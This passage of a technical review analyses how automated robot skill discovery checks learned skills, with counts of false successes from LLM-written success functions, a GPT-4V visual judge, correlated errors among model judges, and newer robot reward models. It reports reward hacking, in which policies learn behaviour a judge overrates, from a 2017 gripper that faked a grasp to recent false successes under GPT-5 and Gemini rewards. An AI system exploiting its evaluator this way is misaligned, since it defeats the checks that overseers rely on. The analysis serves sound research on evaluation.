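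Zhao's counts also show that success functions tend to fail on tasks that require more than moving the gripper to a place. Leaving aside the drawer that was already closed, 303 policies passed their success function, and a person confirmed 117 of them. The person confirmed 95 of 98 policies for the seven tasks that only require moving the gripper, but only 22 of 205 for the other 16 tasks. These policies are not independent, because one bad success function can pass a policy in every generation. Still, the gap is large enough to doubt the hypothesis behind ASD's design, that recognising success is much easier than writing a reward that leads to it. The hypothesis seems to hold for checking a gripper's position, but not for most tasks that involve moving objects.

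### How one wrong verdict leads to the next

When people supply the success function, it can expose a bad reward because the two have different authors. In ASD, the language model writes both, so it may misunderstand a task in the same way each time. Zhao and colleagues describe two cycles that can follow.

A false positive can add a skill to the library that the robot hasn't learned, and this can mislead later proposals. If "Close the drawer with cube A inside" is wrongly marked as learned, for instance, the language model might suggest taking the cube out again. The robot can't learn this because the cube was never in the drawer, but from the record, the new task would seem too hard or its reward badly written. A false skill can also spoil a quest, since training for the next step would start from a state that the robot hasn't reached.

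The second cycle begins when the robot does the task but the success function returns a false negative. The language model then receives a report of failure and changes a reward function that was working. Eureka's standard advice, to rewrite the whole function if the success rate stays near zero, would make this worse. If the success function misjudges every attempt this way, the task is wrongly added to the pool of failures.

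ASD guards against wrongly accepted policies but not wrongly rejected ones, because GPT-4V only sees policies that passed their success function. Zhao and colleagues give three reasons for not checking the rest. Failures are much more common, so checking them would take a lot of resources. Wrongly rejected policies should be rare if success functions are easy to write. And a rejected policy can't contaminate the skill library. The last reason is sound, but the second depends on the doubtful hypothesis that success functions are easy to write. Since nobody examined the rejected policies, ASD's results don't show how many of them worked.

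Writing three success functions per task gives some protection against false negatives, because a learned skill is lost only if all three functions reject it. But it also makes false positives more likely, because one overly lenient function is enough to pass a skill the robot hasn't learned on to GPT-4V.

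## How much does a separate visual check catch?

If ASD had relied on its success functions alone, most of the policies in its library would have failed to do their tasks. ASD therefore passes each policy that meets its success function to a *visual judge*, a vision-language model that decides from images whether the robot did its task. It uses GPT-4V as the judge, and the published counts are detailed enough to calculate how much the judge caught.

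### What GPT-4V gets to see

ASD replays the policy in the simulator, records a video and takes one frame from the start and one from the end. GPT-4V receives both frames and the simulator's state readings for the same moments. The prompt lists the objects on the table and how to tell them apart (cube A has numbers on it, cube B is plain). GPT-4V is instructed to write an analysis that ends in "SUCCESS" or "FAIL". The prompt's example is "Pick up cube A", for which the last image should show the gripper around the cube and the cube above the table.

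Checking the last image covers much of what a loose success function leaves out. The image shows whether a raised cube is between the fingers or balanced on top of them. It also shows whether the cube is still on the table, which exposes a policy that passed ASD's faulty test by closing an empty gripper.

Zhao and colleagues limited the input to two frames to save money, so GPT-4V can't see what happens in between. This matters for tasks that must be done without something else happening along the way. If cube B topples onto another face on its way to the table edge, it may look the same afterwards because all its faces are plain. Each verdict also rests on a single replay. The selected policies for picking up cube A succeeded only about a third of the time as measured by their own success functions, so whether GPT-4V saw a success depended partly on luck.

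### Counting the verdicts

The main results table in the August 2024 preprint lists 22 tasks. For each task, it gives the number of policies that GPT-4V accepted and rejected, and how many in each group a person judged to be working. The totals below sum every row except "Close the drawer", which has no human verdicts because the drawer started closed.

| | Working | Not working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
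| Accepted by GPT-4V | 102 | 9 | 111 |
| Rejected by GPT-4V | 15 | 94 | 109 |
| Total that passed a success function | 117 | 103 | 220 |

Of the policies that passed a success function, 53% worked. This share, called *precision*, rose to 92% among those that GPT-4V also accepted. The GPT-4V check cut the number of accepted policies that didn't work from 103 to nine, but it also rejected 15 that did.

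The 92% is slightly too high because the main table leaves out the last two proposed tasks, putting cube A into the drawer and stacking the cubes. The detailed reports add 83 policies for these tasks. None of them worked, but GPT-4V accepted five, which lowers its precision to 102 of 116, or 88%. The detailed reports also differ slightly from the main table on three other tasks, but this hardly affects the result.

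Zhao's thesis gives lower figures, an average precision of 45% for the success functions and 74% after the visual check. These are averages over tasks, so a task with two accepted policies counts as much as one with 33. The published counts reproduce both figures but show that they cover different sets of tasks. The 45% covers 23 tasks and the 74% only 20, because GPT-4V accepted no policies for the other three, so their precision can't be calculated. On the same 20 tasks, the success functions average 52%, which makes the gain about 22 percentage points rather than 29. However, this comparison leaves out three tasks on which GPT-4V was right every time.

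The pooled figure is higher because most of the accepted policies are for easy tasks. In five of the tasks, the gripper only has to reach an object or move to a place.

| Tasks in the main table | Passed a success function | Of these, working | Accepted by GPT-4V | Of these, working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach cube A, cube B or the plate; move over cube A; move to a target | 89 | 88 (99%) | 75 | 75 (100%) |
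| All others | 131 | 29 (22%) | 36 | 27 (75%) |

On the five easy tasks, the GPT-4V check did more harm than good, because it removed 13 good policies along with the only bad one that the success functions had let through. On the other tasks, it removed 93 bad policies and only two good ones. Those two were also for positioning the gripper, one at the drawer handle and one above cube B. GPT-4V rejected no working policies on tasks that involved moving an object, probably because a lifted plate is easier to see in a still image than a gap of a few centimetres between gripper and cube.

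The 75% is the more useful figure for a robot meant to handle objects, but it is based on only 36 policies. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 59% to 86%, and the true uncertainty is larger because policies trained with the same success function tend to share its mistakes. Zhao and colleagues also made the human judgments themselves and don't describe their criteria.

### Why precision depends on what comes in

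The precision of a check depends on three quantities:

precision = b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·f)

The *base rate* b is the share of incoming policies that work. The hit rate h is the share of working policies that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of non-working policies that it accepts. For the main table, b = 117/220 = 0.53, h = 102/117 = 0.87 and f = 9/103 = 0.087. The top of the fraction is then 0.46 and the bottom 0.50, which gives 92%.

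The same formula is easier to use with odds:

odds after acceptance = odds before × h/f

Here h/f is almost exactly 10, so a "SUCCESS" from GPT-4V multiplies the odds that a policy works by about ten. For the tasks outside the easy five, h/f is 10.6, so GPT-4V was about as good at telling working policies from failures on the harder tasks. Its precision was lower there because many more failures passed the success functions and reached it.

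With a factor of ten, the precision for other base rates would be:

| Policies that work before the check | Accepted policies that work |
|---|---|
| 80% | 98% |
| 53% | 92% |
| 22% | 74% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 2% | 17% |
| 0% | 0% |

Stacking is an example of the last row. GPT-4V accepted four of the 55 stacking policies (7%), which is close to its usual false-alarm rate. But no policy had stacked the cubes, so all four acceptances were wrong.

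Base rates are also relevant to Zhao and colleagues' decision not to show GPT-4V the policies that failed their success function. Saving resources isn't a very convincing reason, since checking every policy for a task would take at most 27 verdicts on two images each, compared with 36 hours of computing on a graphics card.

A better reason not to use GPT-4V to rescue rejected policies follows from the paper's assumption that success functions rarely reject a working policy. Suppose 2% of the rejected policies work. Only 17% of those GPT-4V accepted would work, so rescuing them would add about five failed policies to the library for every working one. A person could still check a random sample of rejected policies to estimate how many working ones ASD loses, without adding any to the library.

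### False skills and five-step plans

A robot that uses the library chooses among skills, and a skill can have many policies. For each of the 23 valid tasks, at least one policy passed a success function. The robot learned 17 of them, so the success functions alone would have listed six skills that the robot didn't have. GPT-4V removed three of these:

- moving the two cubes to separate targets
- closing the drawer with cube A inside
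- swapping the cubes without grasping them

It let through the other three:

- placing cube A in front of the drawer handle
- putting cube A into the drawer
- stacking the cubes

GPT-4V removed 91% of the false policies in the main table but only half of the false skills. All 17 real skills stayed in the library because each still had at least one working policy.

The false skills are harder to remove because one accepted policy is enough to put a task in the library, and ASD makes many attempts. If a judge has a false-alarm rate of f and sees n failed policies, the chance that it accepts at least one is

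1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

provided that its mistakes are independent. With f = 0.087, the chance is 24% for three policies, 60% for ten and 99% for 55. Zhao and colleagues ran the loop three times for the later tasks, which produced 28 failures for putting the cube into the drawer and 55 for stacking. Continuing to practise a task that the robot can't learn therefore makes a false skill almost certain, even if the judge is good.

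Requiring at least two accepted policies per skill would not have helped much here. It would have removed one of the three false skills, putting the cube into the drawer, but also a real skill, pushing the drawer partly open, because each had only one accepted policy. The other two false skills had two and four accepted policies, so they would have stayed.

Errors also add up when a robot combines skills. Suppose a plan uses five stored skills, and each policy has a 92% chance of being sound. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are sound is

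0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66

or about two in three. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 60%, if no plan ever contained more than one bad policy, to 92%, if bad policies always occurred together. A plan made up of the harder skills does much worse, because 0.75⁵ is only 0.24. "Sound" here means that a person confirmed the policy, which doesn't guarantee that it works every time. Even with five sound policies, the plan can still fail.

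### Is the judge independent?

In the abstract of the 2026 journal article, Zhao and colleagues write that the reliability of learned behaviours is "ensured by an independent vision-language model". GPT-4V is certainly a separate model, but independence in the statistical sense is a stronger claim. For behaviour that has failed, it means that

P(both accept) = P(success function accepts) × P(judge accepts)

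ASD's results can't show whether failures that get past the success function are more likely than other failures to get past the GPT-4V judge, because GPT-4V was never given the failures that the success functions had caught.

Zhao and colleagues measured the 92% on policies that had already passed a success function, so the figure already reflects any mistakes that GPT-4V and the success function share. Whether their errors are independent matters for predicting how the check will do with other tasks, other models or more judges. For example, a judge might accept 9% of failures in a general test but 40% of the failures that reach it in practice, if it tends to misread tasks in the same way as the model that wrote the success function.

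Several features of ASD should keep the two checks independent. GPT-3.5 writes the success functions, and GPT-4V judges the results. The printed prompt for GPT-4V doesn't include the success function, so the function's logic doesn't influence the judgment. Most importantly, GPT-4V is given images, which the success function can't use.

But the checks also have a good deal in common:

- OpenAI developed both models, so they may have learned some of the same mistakes.
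- Both models work from the same short task description. If it doesn't say that the robot has to let go of the cube, both may overlook this.
- GPT-4V's state readings come from the same simulator as the numbers in the success function. When Popov and colleagues measured a brick's height from the wrong point, any judge that trusted the number would have made the same mistake.
- GPT-4V's description of the behaviour goes into the prompt for the next reward functions. From the second generation on, the judge has helped to shape the behaviour it is judging, a weaker form of training a robot directly against its judge.

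#### How often models make the same mistakes

Research on other tasks suggests that two models from the same developer are more likely to share errors, but that switching to another company's model would not eliminate shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

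Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. In ASD, similarly, a stronger OpenAI model checks the work of a weaker one.

ASD's use of a different model as judge is probably better than using the same model for both jobs. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images, and models then judged the wrong answers without knowing which model had given them. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the researchers accounted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

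Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this with a panel of nine language models. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

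A different kind of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models made correlated errors, even across vendors. Possible causes include the judges all reading the instructions literally and the human raters following unwritten conventions. The study could not determine which mattered most, but both could affect how a robot task like "stack cube A on top of cube B" is judged.

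Such errors are hard to find by comparing judges. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models that consistently make the same mistake never contradict one another. ASD's detailed reports give the rate at which GPT-4V agreed with the success functions, but this rate is little help in determining which one is right. For reaching cube A, they agreed on only half of the selected policies in the second and third generations. In each disagreement, GPT-4V judged that the robot had failed, but a person agreed with the success function that it had succeeded.

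None of these studies tested judges of robot behaviour, and ASD's own results are more encouraging. GPT-4V rejected 94 of the 103 failures in the main table that a success function had accepted, so the two checks can't have shared many blind spots. The images are the most likely reason, although Zhao and colleagues didn't test GPT-4V with only the images or only the state readings. Given the studies of correlated errors, the same figure may not hold for a different pair of models.

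### Is success easier to specify than reward?

Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that success is easier to specify than reward. This may well be true, because many of ASD's reward functions also failed. But success functions could be easier to write than reward functions and still be wrong too often to be useful. ASD needs them to be right often enough for the visual judge to catch the remaining errors.

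On this table, the selected policies often failed even simple tasks. Five of the nine selected for picking up cube A didn't pick it up. A single bad success function can account for at most three of these failures, one per generation, so at least two of the three functions must have accepted a wrong behaviour.

The share of false policies may still make the success functions look worse than they are. For each success function, ASD selects whichever of three policies has the highest success rate. If the function has a loophole, a policy that exploits it is likely to score highest, and this can happen in every generation. A correct success function for a hard task may never pass any policy. Policies that passed a faulty function are therefore overrepresented among those that reach GPT-4V.

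Better success functions would raise the base rate, which would help as much as a better judge. If 80% of the incoming policies worked, a judge with GPT-4V's error rates would reach a precision of 98%. A current model would probably write better tests than GPT-3.5, but the judge's error rates might not stay the same. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a study of how to divide computing time between producing answers and checking them, found that stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass a fixed check. It also found that adding language-model judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass if the judges share blind spots. It recommends remeasuring the checker's error rates whenever the model that produces the answers changes. For ASD, a person would need to inspect a new sample of accepted and rejected policies after each change of model.

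## How accurate are visual judges of robot behaviour now?

ASD's judge, GPT-4V, was a general model that worked from two images, but researchers were already training models specifically for this job. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), Du, Konyushkova and colleagues treated success detection as visual question answering. The model receives a video and answers yes or no to whether the robot has done the task. They trained Flamingo, DeepMind's vision-language model, on success labels from people, and tested how well it coped with new instructions and scenes. By November 2026, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had surveyed 114 methods for judging robot behaviour.

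The best judges now get more than 90% of verdicts right on some tests and fewer than 80% on others, depending largely on what they have to see to tell success from failure.

### Teaching a judge what failure looks like

Most collections of robot videos consist of successful demonstrations, so a judge trained on them rarely sees a failure. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) makes failures out of successes in two ways. One is to pair a video with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress at putting the pepper on a shelf and no progress at cleaning the pot. The other is to cut the video off early and leave the instruction unchanged. The dataset also includes RoboArena, a set of attempts by real robots that people had already scored, including many natural failures. In total, it has 45,072 examples for training,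 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing.

RoboReward scores the end of an attempt from 1 to 5:

- 1: nothing relevant to the task has changed
- 2: there is a small but insufficient change
- 3: there is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are missing
- 4: one minor requirement is missing
- 5: the robot has met every requirement

The instructions for checking these scores list releasing the gripper at the end as a possible minor requirement, so ASD's disputed stack, in which the robot held one cube in place above the other, might get a 4. Lee and colleagues chose five levels because a simulated robot learned faster from them than from a trained model's yes-or-no verdicts, and because people find them easier to apply consistently than a continuous scale.

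Failed attempts are hard to score at all. If a robot carries a cup halfway to a shelf and drops it, its progress could be 50% or zero. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, avoid the question by having the model learn which of two videos does the task better. They make the pairs in three ways:

- They pair a success with a failure at the same task, or two attempts with different progress scores.
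- They pair videos of two different tasks and give the model the instruction for one of them. The matching video is better, and the other counts as zero progress.
- They pair a successful video with a version in which part of it runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

Robometer also learns to estimate progress and success for every frame, and training minimises the sum of the three errors:

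L = L_preference + L_progress + L_success

For successful demonstrations, the correct progress at frame t of T is defined as t/T, so the third of eight frames counts as 37.5% done. This is easy to compute, but progress rises even while the robot hesitates. The training data contain over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues report that Robometer was 32% better, in relative terms, than earlier models at telling successful attempts from worse ones.

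Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, returned to a yes-or-no verdict. RoboJev receives the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames and, if there are other cameras, the last frame from each. It doesn't write an explanation. The program reads the model's internal scores for the words "true" and "false", z₁ and z₀, and converts them into a probability of success:

p = e^(z₁/T) / (e^(z₀/T) + e^(z₁/T))

Here T is a constant that adjusts the model's confidence, which Chen set to 0.9. If "true" leads by 2, the probability is 90%. A verdict takes about a quarter of a second, and a thousand cost around 19 cents in computing time, so the expense that limited ASD to two frames matters much less now.

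Chen trained RoboJev on 52,598 attempts. For 10,216 of these, the label was an answer that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, both gave with at least 90% confidence. RoboJev could therefore have learned any mistakes the two models share.

### Do specialised judges beat general models?

Lee and colleagues compared 22 models on their 2,831 test episodes, after a person had checked every label. They measured error as the average distance between a model's score and the correct one. If the correct scores were evenly spread, a judge that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The table shows seven of the models.

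| Model | Error on all datasets | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (RoboReward 8B before training) | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

RoboReward 8B came first and GPT-5 mini second. GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage, because Lee and colleagues used it to filter the labels when they built the dataset, and the people who checked the test could see its reasoning. On RoboArena, where the scores originally came from people, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen model.

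The manufactured failures also helped mainly on tests that contain manufactured failures. When Lee and colleagues left them out of the training data for the 4B model, its overall error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but its error on RoboArena stayed at about 0.80. They conclude that manufactured failures teach the model about a wider range of robots and scenes. The improvement could also come partly from the model learning to recognise how the failures were made.

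A later test somewhat supports this less favourable explanation. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources and had 13 models judge whether each one had succeeded. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally. The models were scored on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge gets right, so guessing scores 0.50. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 0.77. RoboReward 8B scored 0.62, while a general Qwen model of the same size scored 0.69. RoboReward gives grades, so converting them to yes-or-no answers may have lost some accuracy. But all five judges built to detect robot failures did worse than every general model except the smallest.

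Chen's two tests show when specialised training helps. One includes 268 attempts by the SO-101, a low-cost arm, in a setting included in RoboJev's training. The other includes 459 attempts from labs, robots or scenes not in its robot training data.

| Judge | Images | Balanced accuracy, SO-101 | Balanced accuracy, unseen settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 frames, plus other cameras' last frames | 95.2% | 78.2% |
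| RoboJev's base model | the same | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 frames | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 frames | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 frames | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Robometer 4B | whole video | 67.7% | 59.8% |

Training raised accuracy by seven percentage points on the familiar arm and did not help elsewhere. Even on the SO-101, RoboJev reached 92.5% on two tasks missing from the training data, while both GPT-6 models reached 96.3% with fewer images. Chen had also looked at the test sets while developing RoboJev, which may have favoured it.

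For a new robot, a current general model is a reasonable first choice of judge. Training a dedicated judge makes more sense for a system like ASD, which always uses the same arm and table. But people would have to label attempts from that table, which is the kind of work ASD was designed to avoid.

#### What a score of 0.77 means for a skill library

Even a judge with the best FailBench score could accept many skills that don't work. Suppose it gets 77% of successes and 77% of failures right. The judge's acceptance then multiplies the odds that a policy works by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3. On ASD's harder tasks, only 22% of the policies that reached the judge worked, so about half of the ones this judge accepted would work.

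Navasardyan and colleagues also found that judges tend to output "success" when the evidence is unclear. A judge that accepts 90% of successes and 36% of failures has the same balanced accuracy of 0.77, but its acceptance multiplies the odds that a policy works by only 2.5. About 41% of the policies it accepts would work.

GPT-4V did better than this in ASD, but it had the simulator's state readings and judged a single, simple scene. Simulated images alone don't seem to make judging easier, since Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.77 on simulated attempts in FailBench and 0.76 on real ones.

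### What judges miss

#### Small physical details

In FailBench, judges did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved. When success depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone all the way in, they performed close to chance. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact.

Lee and colleagues give three examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for reasoning about robots:

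- A robot failed to grip the handle of a drawer, which stayed closed. The model gave it 5 out of 5.
- The robot pulled the drawer open, and the model gave it 2.
- A robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel, and the video ended with the monkey held in the air above it. The model gave it 5.

They then asked the model to describe each video in detail. It identified the objects correctly, including the label on a can of beans, but got the decisive moment wrong. It described fingers closing around the handle in the first video and the monkey being put down in the third. Its description of the second ended before the drawer opened. The model seems to have filled in what usually happens when a gripper approaches a handle.

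Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, measured this weakness by showing judges two images from a simulated kitchen and asking which showed the task closer to completion. Guessing would be right half the time. Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time, and the best earlier method, ROVER, was right 72.1% of the time. Earlier methods did much worse when the images were closer together in time, averaging 73% when the gap was more than seven seconds but 56% when it was between one and five seconds.

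Sudhakar and colleagues then trained a judge on successes and failures by the same policy, starting from the same positions. Its accuracy was 93.6%, and fell by only two points when the images were close together. A version trained only on successes was much worse at telling successes from failures. So judges can learn small differences, but this one was trained on failures of the same policy it judged. ASD trains a new policy up to 27 times per task, and each may fail differently.

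More reasoning doesn't solve the problem for general models. In FailBench, wrong verdicts tended to come with longer reasoning. Cropping the images to the part of the scene that decides the outcome raised the best judge's score by only about two points.

#### Brief events and hidden objects

A judge that sees ten frames can still miss a brief event, although the gaps are shorter than with the two frames that GPT-4V saw. An ASD episode lasts up to 250 time steps, so ten evenly spaced frames are about 28 steps apart. If the gripper touches a cube for ten steps, the chance that no frame shows it is roughly two in three. Chen gives contact, spills and recoveries as examples of events that RoboJev can miss.

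Even so, RoboJev ranked successes above failures more reliably with ten frames than with only the final frame. In the unseen settings, Chen measured an AUROC of 0.89 with ten frames and 0.78 with one. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure.

Some videos don't show whether the robot succeeded. Chen had a person label 200 videos that robot users had shared online, and the outcome was unclear in 65 of them. RoboJev judged 93.3% of the other 135 correctly, but this is little evidence of how it handles the unclear ones. Liang, Lin and colleagues found that none of the 27 judges they tested had a way to report that the video showed too little to judge. When the camera showed nothing relevant to the task, most judges that compared pairs of frames still reported progress.

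More cameras can help. Five judges in the survey's tests had separate inputs for several cameras, and all five did better with a poor main view and two other views than with a good main view alone. In a simulator, adding a camera takes only a few lines of code.

#### The wording of the task

A judge's verdict should not change when someone rewords the instruction without changing its meaning. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboRMBench, which tests this with 2,390 recordings. The same recording can get conflicting scores when the wording changes. Chen calls this a known weakness of visual reward models but did not test RoboJev for it.

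This is a problem for automated skill discovery because a language model chooses how each task is worded. ASD sometimes proposed nearly the same task twice in different words, and a judge might accept a policy under one wording and reject it under the other. Asking about the same video in several wordings would at least show which verdicts change with the wording.

### Judging the result or following the attempt

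The survey's own test, RRM-Bench-1K, separately measures how well judges rank finished attempts by completeness and how many setbacks they notice along the way. A single accuracy score can hide the difference between these abilities. Liang, Lin and colleagues labelled 1,117 videos of real robots doing 52 tasks, marking when the robot made progress and when it lost progress, for example by dropping an object. The ranking measure is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random order.

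| Judge | Ranking of finished attempts | Setbacks noticed | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.65 | 24% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.60 | 20% | 69% |
| Flora-Rewarder (specialised) | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer 4B | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |

The general models in the table, which saw the frames of each video in order, were best at ranking finished attempts. The attempt to which GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score was the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. But the model missed three quarters of the setbacks.

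Setbacks that look like progress were especially hard to detect. General models recognised a dropped object much more often than an object put down in the wrong place. A wrong placement still includes a proper grasp, a smooth movement and a clean release, so the judge has to compare the destination with the instruction to detect the mistake.

These problems stayed hidden partly because researchers often test progress estimates on successful demonstrations, measuring how consistently the estimates rise with time. Liang, Lin and colleagues included a control that ignores the video and uses only elapsed time. It got a perfect score on that measure but detected no setbacks.

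ASD needs the judge to assess only finished attempts, which is what current judges do best. The exceptions are tasks that restrict how the robot reaches the goal, such as sliding a cube without toppling it. A robot that used the judge's score as its reward at every step would depend on the judge's assessment of unfinished attempts, which is less reliable.

### Choosing which errors to make

A judge that gives a probability can be made stricter. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, used this to improve a robot policy with imagined practice. A video model generates what would happen if the robot took certain actions, a visual judge picks out the successful attempts, and the policy trains on those. When Guo and colleagues asked the judge for a simple yes or no, it was too optimistic. They compared its answers with human labels for 40 attempts:

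| | Judge answered "success" | Judge answered "failure" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 15 | 7 |
| Actual failure | 8 | 10 |

Eight of the 23 accepted attempts had failed, so only 65% of the attempts the policy would have learned from were successful. Guo and colleagues changed the rule to accept an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report that this greatly reduced false positives.

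A stricter rule can only turn acceptances into rejections, so the seven false negatives in the table would remain, and the judge would probably reject some of the other 15 successes too. If, for example, it accepted 11 successes and two failures, 85% of the accepted attempts would be real successes, but half of all the successes would be lost. VLAW can discard this many successes because it generates 500 imagined attempts per task in each round.

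For a skill library, the cost depends on how many working policies there are. If a strict judge accepts a fraction h of working policies and a task has k of them, the chance of keeping the skill is

1 − (1 − h)ᵏ

provided the errors are independent. With h = 0.5, a task with six working policies keeps its skill 98% of the time, but a task with only one loses it half the time. ASD's quest for stacking produced a single working policy, so a strict rule could easily have discarded the system's hardest skill.

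Even a strict judge can still accept false skills when a system keeps trying. A judge that accepted only 2% of failures would have a 67% chance of accepting at least one of ASD's 55 failed stacking policies.

Changing how the video is presented can also change the balance between missed setbacks and false reports. When Liang, Lin and colleagues showed GPT-6.1 Sol two frames at a time, it detected 36% of setbacks, up from 24%, but only 33% of the setbacks it reported were real, down from 74%. The other six general models changed in the same direction.

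A threshold such as 0.8 also often means something different in a new setting. RoboJev's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about three percentage points on average on the SO-101, but by 15 points in the unseen settings, where they were often too low. Robometer had a similar problem in those settings. Its AUROC of 0.82 was not far below GPT-6 Astra's 0.86, but its balanced accuracy was 18 points lower. It ranked the attempts fairly well, but the standard cut-off of 0.5 was in the wrong place.

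Chen therefore suggests choosing the threshold using labelled examples from the new setting. For a system like ASD, a person would have to label some of the robot's own attempts, including failures, before the judge could accept any skills.

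## What happens when a robot is trained against its judge?

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers trained robots with a reward learned from people's judgements (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*). People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better behaviour. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the reward. Collecting 5,000 choices took about five hours of human work. *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017) reports that one robot, whose task was to grasp an object, learned to place its gripper in the camera's line of sight, in front of the object, which looked like a grasp on video although the gripper held nothing. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

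An untrained arm would rarely put its gripper in exactly that spot, so if people had just been sorting finished attempts into good and bad, the illusion would have fooled them only occasionally. But their answers shaped the reward, so each mistake made that behaviour more likely, until the robot did it routinely.

### Filtering, selecting and training

ASD uses GPT-4V mainly as a filter, and no policy trains directly on its verdicts. A judge's errors matter more when its scores are used to select the best attempt, because the attempt with the highest score may well be one that the judge overrates. They matter even more when the score is used as a reward, because the policy changes after each batch of attempts to produce more of whatever scored well.

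Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that a judge must be more accurate the harder a system optimises against it. Current judges are already useful as filters. When Robometer, RoboReward or GPT-6.1 Sol ranked attempts in the team's tests, the top tenth contained about twice as many fully completed ones as a random tenth. But none of the 27 judges detected setbacks and wrong placements reliably enough to provide a reward at every step.

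### Learning from a visual reward alone

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, tested what a robot can learn when a visual reward model is its only source of reward. Their model, SOLE-R1, receives the goal in words, the first frame of the video, the most recent frames and its own previous estimate. It writes a short explanation of what has changed, then a progress score p between −100 and 100. The reward at time t is

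rₜ = ψ · clip(pₜ, −c, c)

where "clip" cuts off scores beyond ±c and ψ sets the scale.

The training data include 1.2 million such explanations for 41,000 videos. To get realistic failures in simulation, Schroeder and colleagues inserted random actions into successful demonstrations so that the robot drifted off course, and sometimes let it recover. For real robots, they could only play parts of successful videos backwards.

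They then trained policies from random weights on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot, without demonstrations or any information about true success. With SOLE-R1 as the reward, the robot reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks, compared with seven with GPT-5 and five with Gemini. Robometer and RoboReward led to almost no success except on a few tasks in the Meta-World simulator.

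To find out why training failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared *perceived success*, the highest progress the judge reported during an attempt, with true success. If both are low, the judge has correctly rated the attempt as a failure but given the robot too little guidance to improve. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the policy has learned behaviour that the judge overrates, which is reward hacking. Most failures with SOLE-R1 as the judge came from too little guidance, while most with GPT-5 and the Gemini models came from reward hacking.

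Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and recorded the main error in each failure.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Could not tell the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit because the scene resembled success | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Reported a success that the images contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% |
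| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The 100 attempts cover all the methods, so each column has a small sample, but the difference in false successes is large. Typical false successes came from mistaking a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for a grasp, which are much the same illusions that misled people in 2017.

Three further experiments removed parts of SOLE-R1's training. Without the written explanations, the progress scores became flatter and noisier, so policies learned less but did not exploit the judge more. Without the realistic failures, reward hacking rose substantially, even though the training data still included successes played backwards. Leaving out general exercises in spatial and temporal reasoning also increased reward hacking. A judge that will serve as a reward therefore needs to be trained on a wide range of real failures, because a policy in training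 will produce many failures that no demonstration contains.

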